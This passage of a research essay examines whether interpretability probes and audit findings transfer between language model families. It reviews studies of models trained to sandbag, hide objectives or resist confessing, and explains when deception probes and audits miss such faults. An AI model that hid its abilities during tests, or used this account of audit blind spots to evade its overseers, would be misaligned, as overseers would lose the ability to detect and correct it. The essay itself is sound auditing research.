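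Under these conditions, a probe or circuit from the reference model still doesn't count as evidence about the new one. Comparing the two models' internals could help show that they have similar tendencies, but the new model would still have to meet the condition on test scores. A release that is clearly more capable than its predecessor will usually fail that condition, so the exemption is least useful for the models that most need an audit. Being able to download the weights of a rival's open model also wouldn't be enough for a developer to use it as the reference, because the developer would need all the other information for a full assessment.

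The code makes it easier to reuse hypotheses. When developers identify a model's possible risks, they must consider relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. A worrying feature found in one model could therefore be a reason to investigate a similar one, even if the two models don't meet the conditions for an exemption.

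## What false assurance can assumed transfer give, and which checks prevent it?

When a probe built on one model family flags a problem in a model from another, the auditor can check by looking for the problem in that model directly. ALack of flags is harder to interpret, because either the model doesn't have the problem or the probe doesn't work on it, and the result looks the same. An auditor who assumes that the probe transferred will conclude in both cases that the model doesn't have the problem.

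### Five ways to miss a fault

Suppose an auditor finds a direction for deception in Llama and uses it as a probe on a new model. The new model deceives its users during the tests, but the probe does not detect this. This could happen for any of five reasons.

The map between models may have been fitted on data that didn't include deception. A deception probe carried through it would then be mostly noise, and its failure to flag anything would be almost no evidence that the target model isn't deceptive. Armstrong and colleagues carried a sentiment probe through a map fitted only on mathematics problems. It was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 89.5% for the target models' own probes.

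A transferred probe may be applied at the wrong layer. In Syed's retrained Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, a misalignment direction from the wrong layer had less than half the effect of one from the right layer, even though neither was transferred between models. A transferred probe can have this problem as well as any errors in the map between models.

The target model may deceive through a different mechanism. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. One copy, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks that require tools. Testers used the same recipe to train a deception probe for each copy, using statements it made while pretending to be honest or dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging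 than after a password had restored its abilities, but Oak's were not. The probe may have missed Oak's sandbagging because Oak often botched its tool calls, which doesn't require saying anything false. If the same recipe can work in one copy of a model and fail in another, an auditor has little reason to assume that a probe trained on one model family will work on another.

A dangerous feature may exist only in the target model, like the party-alignment feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen but not in Llama. An auditor who studied only Llama would have had no finding about that feature to transfer to Qwen.

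The probe may read information that the model does not act on, as with the correctness signal that Usama and Chang removed with little effect. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pando* by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. In one example, a model violates a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. The input also states whether the user has authorization, but the rule ignores this. An auditor who found a clear signal for "unauthorized user" inside the model could wrongly conclude that authorization affects the model's decisions.

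The output of most tools in the study mainly reflected which facts were in the input and what their values were. Only gradient-based methods, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the decision, tracked the facts that the model used.

### How much is a clean reading worth?

Suppose 10% of models have a certain fault. A probe that transfers properly catches 90% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm in 5% of the sound ones. Assume that a probe that fails to transfer still fires at the false-alarm rate of 5%, whether or not the model has the fault. If q is the probability that the probe transferred, then

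P(clean reading | fault) = 0.10q + 0.95(1 − q)

P(clean reading | no fault) = 0.95

and by Bayes' rule

P(fault | clean reading) = 0.1 × P(clean reading | fault) / [0.1 × P(clean reading | fault) + 0.9 × 0.95]

| Probability that the probe transferred | Faulty models that give a clean reading | Probability of a fault after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 2.1% |
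| 50% | 52.5% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% |

If the probe is certain to transfer, a clean reading lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.2%. If it transfers half the time, the probability is 5.8%, about five times as high. If it never transfers, the probability stays at 10%.

The result could be even worse if the probe works in reverse, as the truth probe did on statements containing "not", where it ranked false ones above true ones. The probe would then flag faulty models less often than sound ones, so a clean reading would be evidence of a fault.

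### When many audits share one mistake

Reusing a finding also links the errors of different audits. Suppose ten models all have the fault, and ten auditors each use a probe with a 50% chance of transferring. If these chances are independent, the auditors catch between four and five of the models on average, and the chance that they miss all ten is about 0.2%.

Now suppose all ten auditors rely on one published localization, which is either right for every model or wrong for every model. They still catch between four and five on average, but the chance of missing all ten rises to about 30%. The ten clean results would also seem to confirm one another, although they all depend on the same assumption. One auditor who searched for the right layer from scratch could expose the mistake.

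### Six checks, from the map to the target

The checks below start with the cheapest, so that an auditor can reject a bad map or layer before paying to retrain a model.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computes the coverage score for the map and the tool | A map that never covered the tool's region |
| Depth sweep | Tries the tool at several depths in the target | A wrong layer |
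| Random directions | Repeats the test with random directions of the same length | An effect that almost any disturbance would cause |
| Positive control | Plants a known fault in a copy of the target and looks for it with the tool | A different mechanism, or a failure that the earlier checks missed |
| Causal test | Changes the activations that the tool reads and watches the behavior | Information that the model does not act on |
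| Search for exclusive features | Compares the target with a studied model | A fault that the studied model does not have |

A high coverage score shows only that the map had suitable data. In a depth sweep, an auditor tries each layer to find the right one. For steering, the right layer is the one where it produces a visible effect, but finding the right layer for a probe requires examples with known answers. An auditor who has no such examples for the target model can retrain a copy of it to have the fault, then run the sweep on that copy.

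Comparing a direction with random ones tests whether its effect is specific, and Syed's carried directions failed this test. Another useful check is to compare with a harmless retrained copy, which Syed made by training Qwen on secure code with the same settings as for insecure code. The resulting direction separated the secure-code copy from the original model no better than chance (50.0%), compared with 99.6% for the insecure-code copy. This suggests that the direction reflects what the model learned, not retraining in general. But Syed reports an effect size of exactly zero for secure code, which is surprising because retraining usually shifts activations at least slightly.

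The positive control is the most informative check of whether the probe transferred. In the example above, the probe has a 50% chance of having transferred. It would detect a planted fault 90% of the time if it had transferred and 5% of the time if it had not. If it detects the planted fault, the probability of transfer rises to 95%, and a later clean reading on the original target lowers the probability of a real fault to 1.7%. If it misses the planted fault, the probability of transfer falls to about 10%, and a clean reading leaves the probability of a real fault at 9.2%. This calculation assumes that the planted fault is as easy to detect as a real one.

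The testers in the sandbagging study used a quicker version of this control. They told each model to underperform and checked whether its deception scores rose as its accuracy fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so they ignored its probe and avoided a false conclusion. Prompting costs less than retraining, but a model that follows an instruction to underperform may not work the same way as one that has learned to underperform.

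The causal test also requires a model that misbehaves, because a target that seems sound shows no misbehavior to suppress. Haseeb and Tahir reduced misalignment in retrained copies of Qwen by restoring the original outputs of five attention heads. When they made the same change in a copy trained on harmless medical advice, the model's preference between good and bad answers hardly moved (from −0.151 to −0.147). The heads therefore seem to matter for the misalignment and not for medical advice in general.

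The first five checks cannot find a fault that exists only in the target and that nobody has thought to look for. Finding one requires a search such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's, which can also fail. In their artificial data, all the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so an auditor who stops training early is more likely to miss the exclusive ones. When they compared Llama and Qwen, an ordinary crosscoder found one broad party-alignment feature but missed the American exceptionalism feature that their own design had found.

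### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers test auditing tools on "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault. Investigators who do not know the fault try to find it. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, three of the four teams found it. Taylor and colleagues set a harder task. A red team prepared five models (Cedar, Oak and three sound models) and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to raise false suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

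At first, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly and suspected all three sound models. One of those three was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The team also endorsed an unsound model, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its deception probes had flagged Cedar on many of the tests, but the team did not trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts. An auditor can therefore also get false assurance by ignoring a tool that works, and a convincing positive control might have prevented that here.

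With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two of the five right. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden abilities. The same method would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks. These results are examples of what can go wrong, but we can't estimate a general success rate from them because the main game had only one team and five models.

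In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured success rates over many more audits. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, using either documents that described the behavior or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

A tool's results on one kind of model were a poor guide to its results on another, even though all the models came from the same base model and had the same 14 behaviors. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the behavior in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. White-box tools raised the investigator's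 success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest models but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in models with the stronger training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences arise only because some models show the behavior more often. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The training method that made a quirk easiest to detect still varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

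One of the tools tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from the answers of a retrained model from the other family. The tools generally did best when they could compare the retrained model with its original. An auditor of a new model has no such original, and a model from another family is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways.

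Whether an audit tool helps also depends on the type of fault. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 copies of Llama-3.1-8B with biases in medical reasoning, which included choosing lower doses for Asian patients and aggressive treatment for young ones. All three white-box tools helped an AI auditor with the race bias, but steering the model toward honesty lowered the auditor's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

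Zhong and colleagues also tested whether white-box tools add anything to questioning the model. When a model had learned to explain its rule honestly, questioning it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods improved predictions of its decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words, gave no reliable benefit.

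### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults are probably often easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted faults. Szablewski and colleagues recount that steering a model along the average difference between its activations and the original model's was often enough to reveal what it had learned. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that planted false beliefs can be found even more simply, by asking the model whether it has any "surprising beliefs". This is effective because of quirks in the training documents.

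More realistic training can make a fault harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues mixed examples of a quirk into the original data for one stage of OLMo's training, to imitate how a fault might arise during normal development. The activation oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8% of tests on these models. The researchers expect faults from even earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but have not tested this.

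Some planted faults may instead be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so it never had to reason about whether to sandbag. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that change how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the *Pando* models. On average, these kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They retrained all 80 with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*.

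Among the medical models, however, copies with a gender bias revealed less about the bias when they kept more of their original chat quality (rank correlation −0.40). These opposing results mean an auditor can't apply a simple correction for realism.

If a tool misses a planted fault in the target model, the auditor has good reason not to trust it when it reports no faults. Even if it finds the planted fault, the test may have been too easy. An auditor can make the test harder by planting the same fault in several ways, including through another model's answers, and judging the tool by its worst result.

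Natural faults discovered after release would be a better test. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly sycophantic, and suggest that comparing it with an earlier version could have revealed the problem. If OpenAI still has both sets of weights, it could test this and also check whether a sycophancy direction from an open model detects the change.

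### Using a borrowed finding as a lead

Findings from another model family are safer when an auditor uses them to decide what to investigate. They can lead the auditor to a fault that an ordinary search would miss, and following a wrong lead mostly just wastes the auditor's time.

In *AuditBench*, one planted behavior was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when users asked about specific laws. In models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 audits using conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the investigator features from an SAE made for the original Llama model, which did not have the planted behavior. Features for AI governance and criticism of government were active, so the investigator kept asking the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 audits. Activation oracles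 led to success in 14 audits and two black-box tools in 15 each, but an auditor could have downloaded the SAE ready-made. Each time the SAE led to success, the investigator confirmed the bias in the model's own answers, so it did not have to assume that the SAE's features worked as before.

Starting from a location found in another model can save a great deal of searching. Haseeb and Tahir had to rank 368 attention heads in each misaligned copy of Qwen to find the three that the copies shared. An auditor could test those three first in a fourth copy. If they had no effect, the auditor would still need to check the other 365.

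A transferred steering direction can also suggest what to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared features of their crosscoder to transfer a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, and steering with it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as Llama. An auditor could use the steered answers to write test questions, then put them to the unsteered model. Steering shows only that Qwen can be sycophantic, so the auditor needs the unsteered answers to find out whether it normally is.

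Leads can distract an investigator, though. In *AuditBench*, steering models toward honesty reduced the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the investigator spent its limited effort pursuing them. An auditor can reduce this wasted effort by setting a time limit for each transferred lead and reserving part of the audit for a search that ignores them all.
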